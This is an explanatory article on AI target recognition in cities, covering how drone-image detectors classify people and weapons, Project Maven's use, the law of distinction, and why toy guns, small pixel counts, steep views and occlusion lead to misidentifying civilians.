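# AI target identification in cities and the problem of cases missing from the training data

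## What does a machine do when it identifies a target?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data, such as drone video, and assigns them to classes of target. Armed forces have worked on it since the 1960s. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, traces the methods from statistical pattern recognition in the 1970s to template matching in the 1980s, in which a program compares parts of an image with a stored picture of a target such as a fighter jet. Since the 2010s, developers have turned to deep learning, in which a model with millions of adjustable numbers learns from examples what a target looks like.

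Such a model depends on its training examples. Developers can collect many pictures of tanks on open ground. Cities are harder because fighters move among civilians, and people carry and do things that nobody photographed and labelled beforehand. Software that has to sort such a scene into a few classes can report a civilian as a fighter. How this error arises depends on how the software processes an image and what its classes can represent.

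### From the image to the report

A camera frame reaches the software as a grid of numbers that give the colour and brightness of each pixel. The software first scales the grid to a fixed size. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) used 640 by 640 pixels for a small model trained on drone pictures of military scenes. The model is a detector, so it draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a score. It turns pixel values into measures of edges, textures and shapes, layer by layer. It then uses these measures to compute the corners of a possible box and a number for each class, for many positions in the frame at once.

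That number is the confidence score, which lies between 0 and 1. The system uses it to rank the boxes. The score doesn't always equal the probability that a box is correct. Among boxes that score 0.9, the share that are correct can be well below 90%.

The raw output contains far more boxes than there are objects. Where several boxes overlap, many detectors keep only the one with the highest score. The software then drops every box that scores below a threshold that a developer or user has set. All this is quick. For example, the detector that Shuvo and colleagues trained needed about a hundredth of a second per image.

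In video, a tracker links the boxes in successive frames, so that a vehicle keeps one identity as it moves and the user can see its path. Long gaps between frames make this difficult, as do trees and walls that hide the vehicle for a while. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) offers a test set for these conditions, with 18,421 frames from drone videos posted on Telegram, X and YouTube.

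The outcome depends on who or what receives the report. A human operator sees a box around a person or vehicle on a screen. In an autonomous weapon, as Kayser and Pletsch explain, the software compares the sensor data with a target profile, a set of conditions that trigger force. If the data match the profile, the weapon attacks without a person approving that particular target.

### Learning from labelled images

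The model learns what a soldier looks like from labeled pictures rather than written rules. People draw boxes on the pictures by hand and assign a class to each box. During training, the model produces its own boxes for the same pictures, and a formula called the loss measures the total difference in position and class between its boxes and the hand-drawn ones. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. Shuvo and colleagues used 1,700 images with about 4,100 labels, and set some of the images aside for testing.

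Few developers train a detector from scratch. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of detectors for a European defence project. Almost all had first been trained on MS COCO, 328,000 photographs with 91 classes of object, including cars, clocks and apples.

A model can output only the classes in a fixed list, called its label set. Project Maven, the main US military programme for this technology, began in 2017 with 38 classes of object, according to the U.S. Department of War. Shuvo and colleagues used seven: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. There is no class for civilians, so the only kind of person their detector can identify is a soldier, and the correct output for anyone else is no box.

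Liezenga and colleagues instead merged all classes into "person" and "vehicle", so that a family car and a T-72 tank were both labelled "vehicle". They point out that a human operator would then have to judge how threatening each object is. With finer classes, that judgement would come from whatever the labellers entered.

### Counting right and wrong detections

Suppose a frame shows a street with four rifles, and a detector draws five boxes labeled "rifle". The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest confidence score.

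| Box | Score | What is in it | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | rifle | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 2 | 0.90 | rifle | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 3 | 0.80 | folded umbrella | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 4 | 0.70 | rifle | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 5 | 0.40 | broom | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The umbrella and the broom are false positives, objects that the detector wrongly classed as targets. The fourth rifle, which has no box, is a miss. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 60 per cent. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector found, here 75 per cent. Raising one tends to lower the other. With a threshold of 0.85, only the first two boxes would remain, so there would be no false positives, but the detector would miss half of the rifles.

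Average precision (AP) condenses the whole table into one figure. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) describes the steps, which are the same for pigs and tanks: ranking all boxes by score, working out precision and recall after each one, plotting precision against recall and taking the area under the curve. In the example, precision is 100, 100 and 75 per cent when the detector finds its first, second and third rifle, and the missed rifle counts as zero, so the average is 69 per cent. Researchers usually then average AP over all classes and call the result mean average precision.

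Shuvo and colleagues measured a mean average precision of 70 per cent, a precision of 71 per cent and a recall of 66 per cent on simulated night-vision pictures. Roughly three in ten of the system's reports were wrong, and it missed about one object in three. The pictures were daylight images from the same collection as the training data, with a green tint and more contrast, so the figures do not predict performance on a real night in another place.

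Scoring conventions affect how well such figures predict performance in use. A detector's box counts as correct only if it overlaps the hand-drawn one closely enough, and the overlap must often be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Liezenga and colleagues found that some detectors scored lower because their boxes left out the barrel of a tank's gun, an omission that would hardly matter to an operator.

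The other convention matters more in a city. *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) explains that detection metrics don't count true negatives, the cases in which the software correctly drew no box. The table above would be the same whether the software had correctly ignored twenty unarmed people in the street or two thousand. Precision and recall therefore don't measure what share of civilians the software mistakes for targets.

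### Three uses, and where each stands in 2026

The same detector can help an analyst search video, help a commander choose targets, or steer a weapon. An incorrect detection has different consequences in each case.

The analysis of drone video came first. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more footage than their analysts could watch, and Project Maven was meant to have software pick out the objects of interest. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow task in which no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that special forces in Somalia disconnected the first version as useless, and that even after they had found some use for it, its detections were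 wrong more often than right. Maven was nevertheless running at more than 60 sites by 2018. In 2026 this kind of analysis is routine, and much of its output goes into a larger system.

That larger system is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It is a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses "Maven" for the whole programme, including target recognition, and "Maven Smart System" for the platform that displays the results. The platform also takes in radar, signals intelligence, satellite images and documents. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024.

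In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target the software has detected, compares the weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike, all in the same program. Analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, but it is unclear how much they check. Kraus quotes an officer from the book who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the software in quick succession.

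Maven grew fastest after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to find possible targets and passed them to the Ukrainians, 267 on the busiest day by Kraus's account. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a contract to open the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field. Every combatant command had it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reported that NATO bought a version in 2025 and declared it fully operational in June 2026. A new licence has covered the whole US Marine Corps since October 2026.

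*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) covers the licence and also relays the officials' best-known figure, that with Maven's help they identified and bombed more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign. The figure shows scale and speed, but it does not separate the targets that a detector found from those that came from other feeds or earlier planning, and it does not measure how many were correct.

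Onboard target recognition appeals most to militaries where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, but nobody can then correct a mistaken identification. In 2023 Kayser and Pletsch found that most weapons with target recognition still had an operator who approved each attack, although a manufacturer could easily remove that step. They also warned that outsiders can seldom verify what such products do. For example, Ukrainian forces captured a Russian Lancet drone with a processor suited to image recognition, but the same part could have been used for navigation.

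American efforts have gone less well than the advertising for such weapons suggests. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a March 2026 podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the US drones she had investigated. Engineers had adapted Maven's models to run on the drone itself and trained them on large amounts of data about Chinese ships. The models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but fitting them to many types of drone proved difficult, and they arrived late. Manson also relayed an argument she had heard about acceptable risk, that a crude detector could be good enough in a stretch of sea that merchant ships have had time to leave, because almost anything still afloat there may be hostile. That reasoning fails in a city full of civilians. For cities in 2026, then, decision support is the use with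 the most evidence behind it, at least on the American side.

### Why a legal status does not fit in a label

The rule of distinction, a basic rule of the law of war, requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to direct it only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. They must also verify targets and, when in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, treat that person as one. People have these duties whatever software they use.

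The labels "person", "vehicle" and "rifle" describe appearance, so a labeller can settle them by looking at the picture, and a second labeller will mostly agree. "Fighter" and "civilian" are legal statuses that depend on conduct and on membership of an armed force or group. Conduct can change a person's legal position within minutes. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection while doing so, and a soldier who surrenders gains it. Kayser and Pletsch call legal status fluid for this reason, and use this as one of their arguments against autonomous weapons that target people.

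A picture may show a uniform, but it rarely shows whether a man belongs to an armed group, what he did a minute earlier, or why he is carrying a rifle. In a city at war, he may be a fighter or he may be guarding a shop. A labeller who has to enter "fighter" for such a picture can only guess from his clothes, weapon, location and companions, and a model trained on these labels learns to reproduce the guess. Adding more classes does not supply the missing facts. Other sources, such as intercepted calls or a record of earlier movements, sometimes can, which is one argument for combining many feeds. Anyone who then concludes that the man is a fighter is inferring it from all of these sources, and that inference can also be wrong.

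A strike in Syria in 2019 shows how much the two questions can differ. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reconstructs it from Manson's book and earlier interviews by the US broadcaster NPR. While US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha, Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the detector still made no error that precision or recall would measure, because the object it reported as a vehicle was a vehicle.

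## Why can a child with a toy gun be classed as an armed fighter?

At Barisha, the software may have identified the vehicle correctly even though the attackers misjudged the men. But the software can also misidentify an object, such as by labeling a toy gun as a rifle, and an operator who trusts that label may then mistake the child holding it for a fighter.

Dawes (2021), in *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban as nations pour billions*, asked whether autonomous weapons could tell hostile soldiers from 12-year-olds playing with toy guns. The example is hypothetical, as he cited no strike in which a weapon had made this mistake. He accepted that people also misidentify targets, and mentioned a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. He worried more about the scale of an algorithm's errors, because one algorithm might run in weapons across a whole continent. If a model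 mistakes a certain kind of toy for a rifle, every copy will do the same until somebody replaces the model.

The general problem of military robots among civilians is older than his article. Stanford CIS (2011) lists a chapter by Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello, in a book on robot ethics, on moving robotic warfare from "non-civilian to civilian theaters". In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that war often requires understanding the intentions behind people's actions, which robots cannot do. Heller (2023), a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons against most of their critics, quotes the warning and concedes that it is true of present machines.

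Heyns's point is about what a person thinks, but much of the toy-gun error occurs earlier, when the system computes a class from an image.

### Scores that have to add up to one

Take a classifier with three classes, "armed person", "unarmed person" and "vehicle", and give it a picture of a child holding a plastic rifle. Its last layer computes a raw score for each class. A raw score can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one means that the picture has more of the features that went with that class in training. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "armed person", 0.5 for "unarmed person" and −1.0 for "vehicle". Many classifiers then apply a formula called softmax:

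$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here *z* stands for a raw score, *K* for the number of classes and *e* for the constant 2.718. Taking *e* to the power of each raw score makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. In the example the three powers are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which total 9.41. The results are 0.79 for "armed person", 0.18 for "unarmed person" and 0.04 for "vehicle", which add up to 1 apart from rounding. The software reports an armed person with a confidence score of 0.79.

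Subtracting 10 from every raw score gives −8.0, −9.5 and −11.0. This divides each power of *e* by the same factor, about 22,000. The factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the results are again 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. Softmax's output depends only on the differences between the raw scores, not on their overall level, so a picture with strong features of an armed person can produce the same output as a picture with hardly any features of anything.

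The classifier has to assign every image to one of its listed classes. Its scores add up to 1, so with three classes the highest can never fall below one third, even for a picture of a dog or an empty street. A child with a toy gun can therefore be classed as an armed fighter just by looking more like one than like anything else on the list, even if the resemblance is slight. If the only classes were "soldier", "tank" and "truck", a child with empty hands would probably be classed as a soldier, because children look even less like tanks and trucks.

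Developers can add a class for "none of these". If it had a raw score of 3.0 in the example, it would take 0.68 of the total, and "armed person" would drop to 0.25. But the model learns when to give that class a high score from the example pictures developers choose for it. If they included dogs, bins and lamp posts but no toys, nothing in the training taught the model to put a toy gun in that class.

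### Detectors that can reject everything

Many detectors avoid the forced choice by scoring each class separately. They use the sigmoid formula, 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), to turn each raw score *z* into a number between 0 and 1. The table applies both formulas to the same raw scores.

| Class | Raw score | Softmax | Sigmoid | Raw score minus 10 | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed person | 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.88 | −8.0 | 0.79 | below 0.001 |
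| Unarmed person | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.62 | −9.5 | 0.18 | below 0.001 |
| Vehicle | −1.0 | 0.04 | 0.27 | −11.0 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |

The sigmoid scores do not have to add up to 1. When all the raw scores are low, all the sigmoid scores fall below the threshold and the detector draws no box. This kind of detector can therefore leave a child with a toy gun unlabeled, which a softmax classifier with only those three classes cannot do.

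The detector also has to learn from its training pictures what to ignore. The loss that Shuvo and colleagues used to train their drone detector had a part for objectness, which penalises the model when it is wrong about whether there is any object at a given spot. Every part of a picture without a hand-drawn box counts as background, so training pushes down the scores of roofs and trees. If the pictures include civilians without boxes, the model learns to give people like them low scores too. But if the only people in the pictures are soldiers, nothing in the training teaches the model to distinguish soldiers from other people, and any upright figure with two legs may pass the threshold.

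That detector's labels come from KIIT-MiTA, a public collection of drone pictures that Sherpa.ai (2026) also used in *Federated Learning for Object Detection*. "Soldier" is the only class for a person, so a detector trained on these labels can either draw a box marked "soldier" around a child with a toy gun or draw no box.

Drawing no box around the child is better than labelling the child a fighter, but it can still put civilians at risk. If a tank is in the same street and the detector marks it correctly, the operator's screen shows one box around the tank and nothing around the child or anyone else nearby. The law of war requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, but the software does not help them do this because it cannot mark civilians. An operator who is used to the boxes may assume that a street without any is empty.

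Adding a class for children would not easily solve the problem either. Labellers would need many pictures of children taken from drone altitude, and a child's height is hard to judge from directly above.

### A missing example, a lookalike and a real gun

The arithmetic explains how the system can choose a wrong class, but not why that class had the highest raw score. There are at least three possible reasons. The training pictures may have contained no such case, the toy may look the same as a rifle in the picture, or the gun may be real and its holder a civilian. Each needs a different remedy, so it helps to apply these explanations to harder cases than the toy gun. The cases that follow are hypothetical.

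Suppose a model's training pictures show hundreds of men holding rifles and hundreds of people with empty hands, but nobody with a stick, a toy or a folded umbrella. In these pictures, a long thin object in someone's hands always goes with the label "armed person". The model can therefore keep its loss low by detecting that shape alone, without using finer details such as the curve of a magazine or the width of a stock. When it is later given an image of a boy carrying a stick, it gives "armed person" a high score. The remedy in this case is to add pictures of sticks and toys labelled as harmless. Relying on the long thin shape then raises the loss, and the model has to learn the finer details if it can.

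An experiment with KIIT-MiTA gives some idea of how much a narrow set of training examples can weaken a detector. In *Federated Learning for Object Detection*, researchers divided the training pictures among four imaginary drones, giving each a different mix of classes. They trained a separate detector on each drone's share and another on all the training pictures, then tested them on the same test pictures. With their best model, the detectors trained on one share had a mean average precision of 47 per cent on average, against 73 per cent for the detector trained on everything. For missiles, the figures were 32 and 73 per cent.

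The comparison only partly measures the effect of variety, because each share was also smaller than the whole collection, and a smaller training set alone makes a detector worse. It also covers only classes that the detectors were trained on. The collection has no class for toy guns, and the researchers didn't test their detectors on one. Their training program automatically mirrored the pictures, changed their size and shifted their colours, which is standard practice. This helps a detector recognise a tank from the other side or in a different light, but it can't turn a picture of a rifle into a picture of a toy gun.

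From high enough, a drone's camera records a boy's stick and a man's rifle as the same short dark line. The model uses only the pixels, so it must give identical pictures the same class. Suppose that among 100 such pictures from a city, 60 show rifles and 40 show sticks or toys. Classifying them all as "armed" produces 40 errors, and classifying them all as "unarmed" produces 60. No training can reduce the number of errors below 40. More training pictures would at best help the model settle on a score of about 0.6 for "armed", and even that score would be misleading in a district where sticks are far more common than rifles.

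A better view helps in this case. The drone can fly lower, use another sensor, or watch for longer until the boy turns or puts the stick down. Even a sharp image may not be enough to tell an exact replica from a real rifle, and then the clues have to come from how the child handles it.

A developer sees the same wrong label whether the training data lacked examples or the picture was too poor. To find out which, the developer can collect pictures of sticks and toys taken from the same height, retrain the model with them and test it on new ones. If it makes fewer errors, the examples had been missing. If it makes just as many, and people can't tell the objects apart in the same small pictures either, the pictures probably lack the information. The test isn't conclusive, because a model can also fail to improve when it is too small or there are too few new examples.

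Unlike a child with a toy gun, a farmer who carries a rifle to guard his animals is correctly classed as an "armed person". The mistake happens afterwards, when an operator or another piece of software treats "armed person" as if it meant "fighter". A better camera, if anything, makes this mistake more likely, because a sharper picture of the rifle raises the score for "armed person". Adding pictures of farmers to the training data helps only to the extent that farmers look different from fighters, and in many wars they don't. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that some conflicts involve civilians who take up arms at particular moments. In those conflicts, the same man can be a farmer one day and a fighter on another, wearing the same clothes.

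Avoiding this mistake with the farmer therefore requires either information about him from outside the image or a rule that a weapon alone is never enough to make a person a target. In a country where many households own a rifle, such a rule would prevent many errors that better recognition could not.

Armed groups recruit children, which undermines the assumption that makes the toy-gun example so persuasive, that a child is always a civilian. A 14-year-old boy to whom an armed group has given a real rifle may be a fighter. Recruiting children is unlawful, but under the law of war a child who takes a direct part in the fighting is not immune from attack. Lawyers disagree about how much restraint soldiers owe him. A system that recognised children perfectly would not settle the boy's legal position, but it could still be useful. A commander might decide that the software should never propose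 a child as a target, whatever the law permits, and accept that it would not report some armed boys.

The child may also have stopped fighting, or may only have cooked and carried messages. His age, what he is holding and his role in the fighting are separate facts, but a single label such as "armed fighter" combines them.

### Can the way a person looks settle what the person intends?

Critics of autonomous weapons often go further and say that better recognition could never be enough. Their argument about intent can be set out like this:

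1. Whether soldiers may lawfully attack a person can depend on what that person is doing and means to do.
2. A camera records how people look and move, but not what they mean to do.
3. People with different intentions can look and move alike.
4. A recognition model works only from the data it receives, so it must treat people alike if they look and move alike in those data.
5. Therefore recognising how people look cannot, by itself, settle whether soldiers may attack them.

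Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that relating to a suspect as a fellow human being helps police officers read the person's intentions, whereas a machine has no emotions from which to predict those of others. The report also warns that commercial video software that is supposed to spot weapons may miss tone of voice or facial expression. In the toy gun case, a drone far above the street would not hear the children laughing, as an officer standing near them would.

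That passage concerns policing, where the law allows lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, so misjudging someone's intentions is immediately serious. In war, soldiers may attack even a sleeping enemy fighter, so intentions matter less, at least once it is clear that someone is a fighter.

Wood attacks the first premise on this ground. Critics often use surrender as their example. The treaty protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and the person surrendering must make that intention clear, so the other side doesn't have to guess at hidden thoughts. The accepted signs are outward ones, such as laying down arms, raising both hands or showing a white flag. Wood says that machines can recognise these signs reliably and that some existing weapons already do.

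The reply works for surrender because a surrendering soldier wants the enemy to understand. A child at play isn't signalling anything to a drone and may not know it is there. The child also has no duty to make anything clear, since civilians are protected without having to ask. Wood's argument is strongest in wars between uniformed armies, where the machine mostly has to match clothing to an enemy uniform. In many city wars, the fighters don't wear uniforms, and neither does the child.

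A second reply challenges the premises about cameras. Soldiers cannot see intentions either, so they infer them from posture, movement and surroundings, and a model can learn to use the same clues. In a single picture, a child pointing a toy rifle may look just like a small fighter taking aim, but half a minute of video may show the difference. Children at play run about in the open, swap weapons, fall over and get up again, and their guns have no recoil, whereas a fighter under fire keeps to the walls. A model that receives the whole video may therefore be able to tell the two apart, in which case the third premise applies to fewer cases.

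Besides the toy guns, Dawes gave the example of civilians fleeing a battle and insurgents making a tactical retreat. Both groups run in the same direction, perhaps in similar clothes, and some of the civilians may be carrying long bundles. Video helps less here than it does with children at play.

Labels for intentions would have the same problem as the label "fighter". To label a training video "about to attack" or "only playing", a labeller would often need to know what happened next or have a reliable investigation to consult.

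Human Rights Watch, again writing about policing, notes that people may behave differently in front of a machine. They may not know how they are supposed to act, and the machine may misclassify their fear as a threat. In a city with drones overhead, this could affect everyone. A man who runs for cover when he hears a rotor may look like a fighter with something to hide. Training videos of people who did not know they were being filmed would be a poor guide to how he behaves.

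Heller is willing to grant that machines lack common sense and compassion, but says this counts against them only if it makes them comply with the law less well than human soldiers do. Human targeting is not a high standard in this respect. In so-called signature strikes, drone crews attack groups of men without knowing who they are, because the men share outward characteristics that commanders associate with terrorism. Heller says the vast majority of drone killings have been of this kind. He raises these strikes in reply to a different objection, that autonomous weapons reduce their victims to data, but they are also relevant to judging intent. Even without autonomous weapons, the crews inferred from the men's appearance that they were fighters.

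That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a human operator solves the problem. It is a weaker defence of the machine, since signature strikes show how badly the inference can go. Whether software or soldiers make it better from the same video has to be measured, and the argument about intent cannot settle it. That argument shows only that appearance is not enough by itself. Neither reply refutes this, because the farmer with his rifle can stand in full view of a perfect camera for an hour and still be impossible to classify.

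This matters most for an autonomous weapon whose target profile is a person with a gun. With a decision-support system, someone can ask who the farmer is, or wait to see what the child does next. Wood holds that the law judges how soldiers use a weapon more than the weapon itself, and gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that might also strike civilian construction vehicles. Using it may be lawful where there are few such vehicles and destroying the enemy's tanks is important enough, and unlawful elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a detector that cannot tell a toy from a rifle might be acceptable over a trench line that civilians left months ago. Its users would have to expect the error over a street where children play, and would need a very good reason for not choosing something else.

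## What does a city do to the image the machine sees?

A drone camera over a city rarely gives a view clear enough to tell a toy from a rifle. People look small and are seen from above, walls and other people partly hide them, and smoke or shade makes their outlines fainter. These effects occur at different steps between the camera and the operator's screen, so a fix for one may not help with another.

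### How many pixels make a person?

Suppose a drone's camera has a view 10 degrees wide, spread over 1,920 pixels, and points at a street 1,500 metres away. The picture spans 2 × 1,500 × tan 5°, or 262 metres, so each pixel covers about 14 cm. Seen from the side, an adult 1.7 metres tall is about 12 pixels high, a 90 cm rifle is about 7 pixels long, and a 60 cm toy is about 4.

Real systems work at similar resolutions. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a resolution of 15 cm per pixel for Gorgon Stare, a US system that watches a city-sized area from 7,000 metres up.

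The difference between 7 pixels and 4 can easily disappear. If a fighter turns his rifle 48 degrees away from side-on, it appears as short as the toy. Its thickness doesn't help either, because a barrel 3 cm thick covers only about a fifth of a pixel's width, and the camera blends it with the background.

The detector may receive less detail than the camera records, because the software first scales each frame to a fixed size. The table compares the original frame with the same frame shrunk to 640 pixels across, and with a view that an operator has zoomed in to a 2-degree field of view.

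| View | Ground per pixel | Adult | Rifle | Toy | Width of scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees, 1,920 pixels | 14 cm | 12 pixels | 7 pixels | 4 pixels | 262 m |
| 10 degrees, shrunk to 640 pixels | 41 cm | 4 pixels | 2 pixels | 1 pixel | 262 m |
| 2 degrees, 1,920 pixels | 2.7 cm | 62 pixels | 33 pixels | 22 pixels | 52 m |

The image shrinks again inside the model. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) points out that convolutional networks, a common type of image model, reduce the resolution from layer to layer, which leaves little information about people who were already small. In many detectors, the finest grid for placing boxes has one cell for every 8 by 8 pixels. An adult in the shrunken frame would be half as high as one cell. Too little of the person's shape is left for the model to propose a box, so it fails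 before it can choose between classes.

Scaling greatly affected detection in a search-and-rescue study, *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026). Venkat and Anjali trained a detector on pictures from mountain searches, then tested it on video from a drone 117 metres above someone walking on a trail. They counted how often the walker was among the detector's 16 highest-scoring detections. This happened in 2 per cent of frames when the whole frame was shrunk to 640 pixels, and in 92 per cent when the same frames were cut into 24 tiles at full resolution, which took 24 times the computation. This was an easy case because the walker wore red on bright gravel. At 9 metres the tiles did far worse than the whole frame, 4 per cent against 69, probably because the person was now much larger than the people in the training pictures. A drone that changes height would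 therefore need to change its settings too.

Zooming in provides enough pixels, but only for one spot. With a 2-degree field of view, the rifle is 33 pixels long and the toy 22, but the frame covers only a twenty-fifth of the original area. Someone has to decide where to zoom before the detector has found anything there, and the other children with the same toys may be outside the frame, 40 metres down the street.

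A rule of thumb for human observers gives a sense of what 14 cm per pixel allows. John Johnson created it in 1958, and *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018) gives a modern form:

$$p = \frac{(n/n_{50})^{x}}{1 + (n/n_{50})^{x}}, \qquad x = 2.7 + 0.7\,\frac{n}{n_{50}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that an observer with enough time succeeds at a task, *n* is the number of pairs of pixels across the target's narrower side, and *n*₅₀ is the number of pairs needed to succeed half the time. The usual value of *n*₅₀ is 1 for noticing that something is there, 4 for telling a person from a car, and 6.4 for telling a woman from a man. In the example, an adult with shoulders 50 cm wide covers 1.8 pairs, so the formula gives a 92 per cent chance of noticing the adult, a 9 per cent chance of recognising a person and a 3 per cent chance of telling the person's sex. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch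 caution in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* that the original criteria no longer match current research. Software also does not necessarily fail where people do. The order of difficulty is still useful, because noticing that something is in the street takes far fewer pixels than telling what it is.

Weapons are harder to detect than the people who carry them. In *Optimizing Performance of Real-time Detection and Classification for Military Personnel and Weapons* (2024), a detector found 87 per cent of the people but only 66 per cent of the guns in frames from YouTube videos. The guns' smaller size may not be the only reason, since the model had already learned to detect people from another dataset, which had no class for guns.

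### Tall buildings force a steep view

The 12-pixel height for an adult is for a view from the side, which a drone over a city often can't get. If the drone looks across a street 12 metres wide from behind a building 15 metres high, the building hides the whole street unless the camera points down by more than 51 degrees. At 60 degrees, the camera sees only the 3 metres of road furthest from the building, and an adult standing there is about 6 pixels high. From directly overhead, only the adult's head and shoulders are visible, and they are 4 pixels wide. The drone can look along the street instead, but then it can't see into the side streets.

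The model may still compute clear edges and shapes from an unfamiliar view of a person, but they don't match what it learned to associate with people. Most training photographs show people upright and from the ground. Venkat and Anjali tested a version of their detector trained only on such photographs, with the camera pointing straight down. The walker was among its top 16 detections in at most 18 per cent of frames from 60 metres up. The test can't separate the effect of the angle from that of the height, since both differed from the training photographs.

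*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment, which changed one thing at a time. The researchers rotated a single object in each of a set of ordinary photographs and filled the gap with matching background. On average, five modern detectors missed 94 per cent more of these objects than they did in the original photographs. Shrinking the objects raised misses by 106 per cent. Rotating an object in the plane of a photograph isn't the same as seeing it from above, but people in overhead pictures appear at every angle to the frame, and few detectors have learned from photographs of people lying sideways.

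### How detectors do on military footage

In May 2026, Liezenga and colleagues presented a test of eight model families on real military footage. The footage consisted of 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with labels for 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles, some of them behind trees or in the rain. None of the model families had been trained on military images, and the footage was not public, so no developer could have trained on it by accident.

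The best average precision was 29.3 per cent at a matching threshold of 50 per cent overlap. On a stricter measure, which averages results over thresholds from 50 to 95 per cent, the best score in these aerial images was 58.9 per cent for objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels and 8.1 per cent for objects under 32 by 32 pixels. The adult in the pixel example, 12 pixels high, is in the smaller group.

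Some of that last failure comes from the measure. If a person is 12 pixels high and 4 wide, and the predicted box is the right size but one pixel too far to the left, the two boxes share 36 pixels and together cover 60, an overlap of 60 per cent. This passes the looser threshold but fails most of the stricter ones, while a box one pixel off around a large tank would pass nearly all of them. An operator would accept either box, so the stricter figures understate how well detectors find small people. But the looser figures are low too, and the best model on aerial images reached only 27.1 per cent.

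That model had been trained further on VisDrone, a collection of civilian drone pictures from Chinese cities and suburbs. Before the extra training, it had scored 17.5 per cent on pictures taken from the air. But its score on pictures taken from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent. Another detector, YOLO11, rose from 13.3 to 18.8 per cent from the air and fell from 26.7 to 10.6 per cent on the ground. The models apparently learned from the civilian pictures what people and cars look like from above, but lost some of what they had learned about the view from the ground. A force that wants one model for both drones and vehicles on the street would need to train it on pictures from the air and the ground.

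These results may not hold in a city. All the aerial pictures came from a military site in France and all the ground pictures came from Norway, some of them taken in snow, so differences between the two views may also reflect the location. Neither site had a city's crowds and damaged buildings, which would probably make the task harder. However, a fielded system may well do better than these models, because armies can train on their own footage, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still necessary. Because all classes were merged into "person" and "vehicle", the results don't show whether a detector could tell soldiers from civilians.

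### Walls, railings and crowds

A wall or a parked car hides one large part of a person, whereas railings, branches and washing on a line hide many small parts. This pattern of cover matters a great deal, as does the amount.

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested this with pictures of 18 types of military vehicle. CLIP is a family of models that match pictures with written descriptions, so they can sort vehicles into types without special training. The researchers covered between 0 and 100 per cent of each picture with grey, in steps of 5 per cent. Sometimes they used a solid block or broad bars, and sometimes thin streaks like rain or small dots like snow. They then averaged the accuracy over all the steps and expressed it as a share of the accuracy on uncovered pictures. One of the better models scored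 79 per cent for the block and 81 per cent for the bars, but 62 per cent for rain and 60 per cent for snow. With about 80 per cent of the picture covered, bars had cost it 22 percentage points of accuracy and rain had cost it 60.

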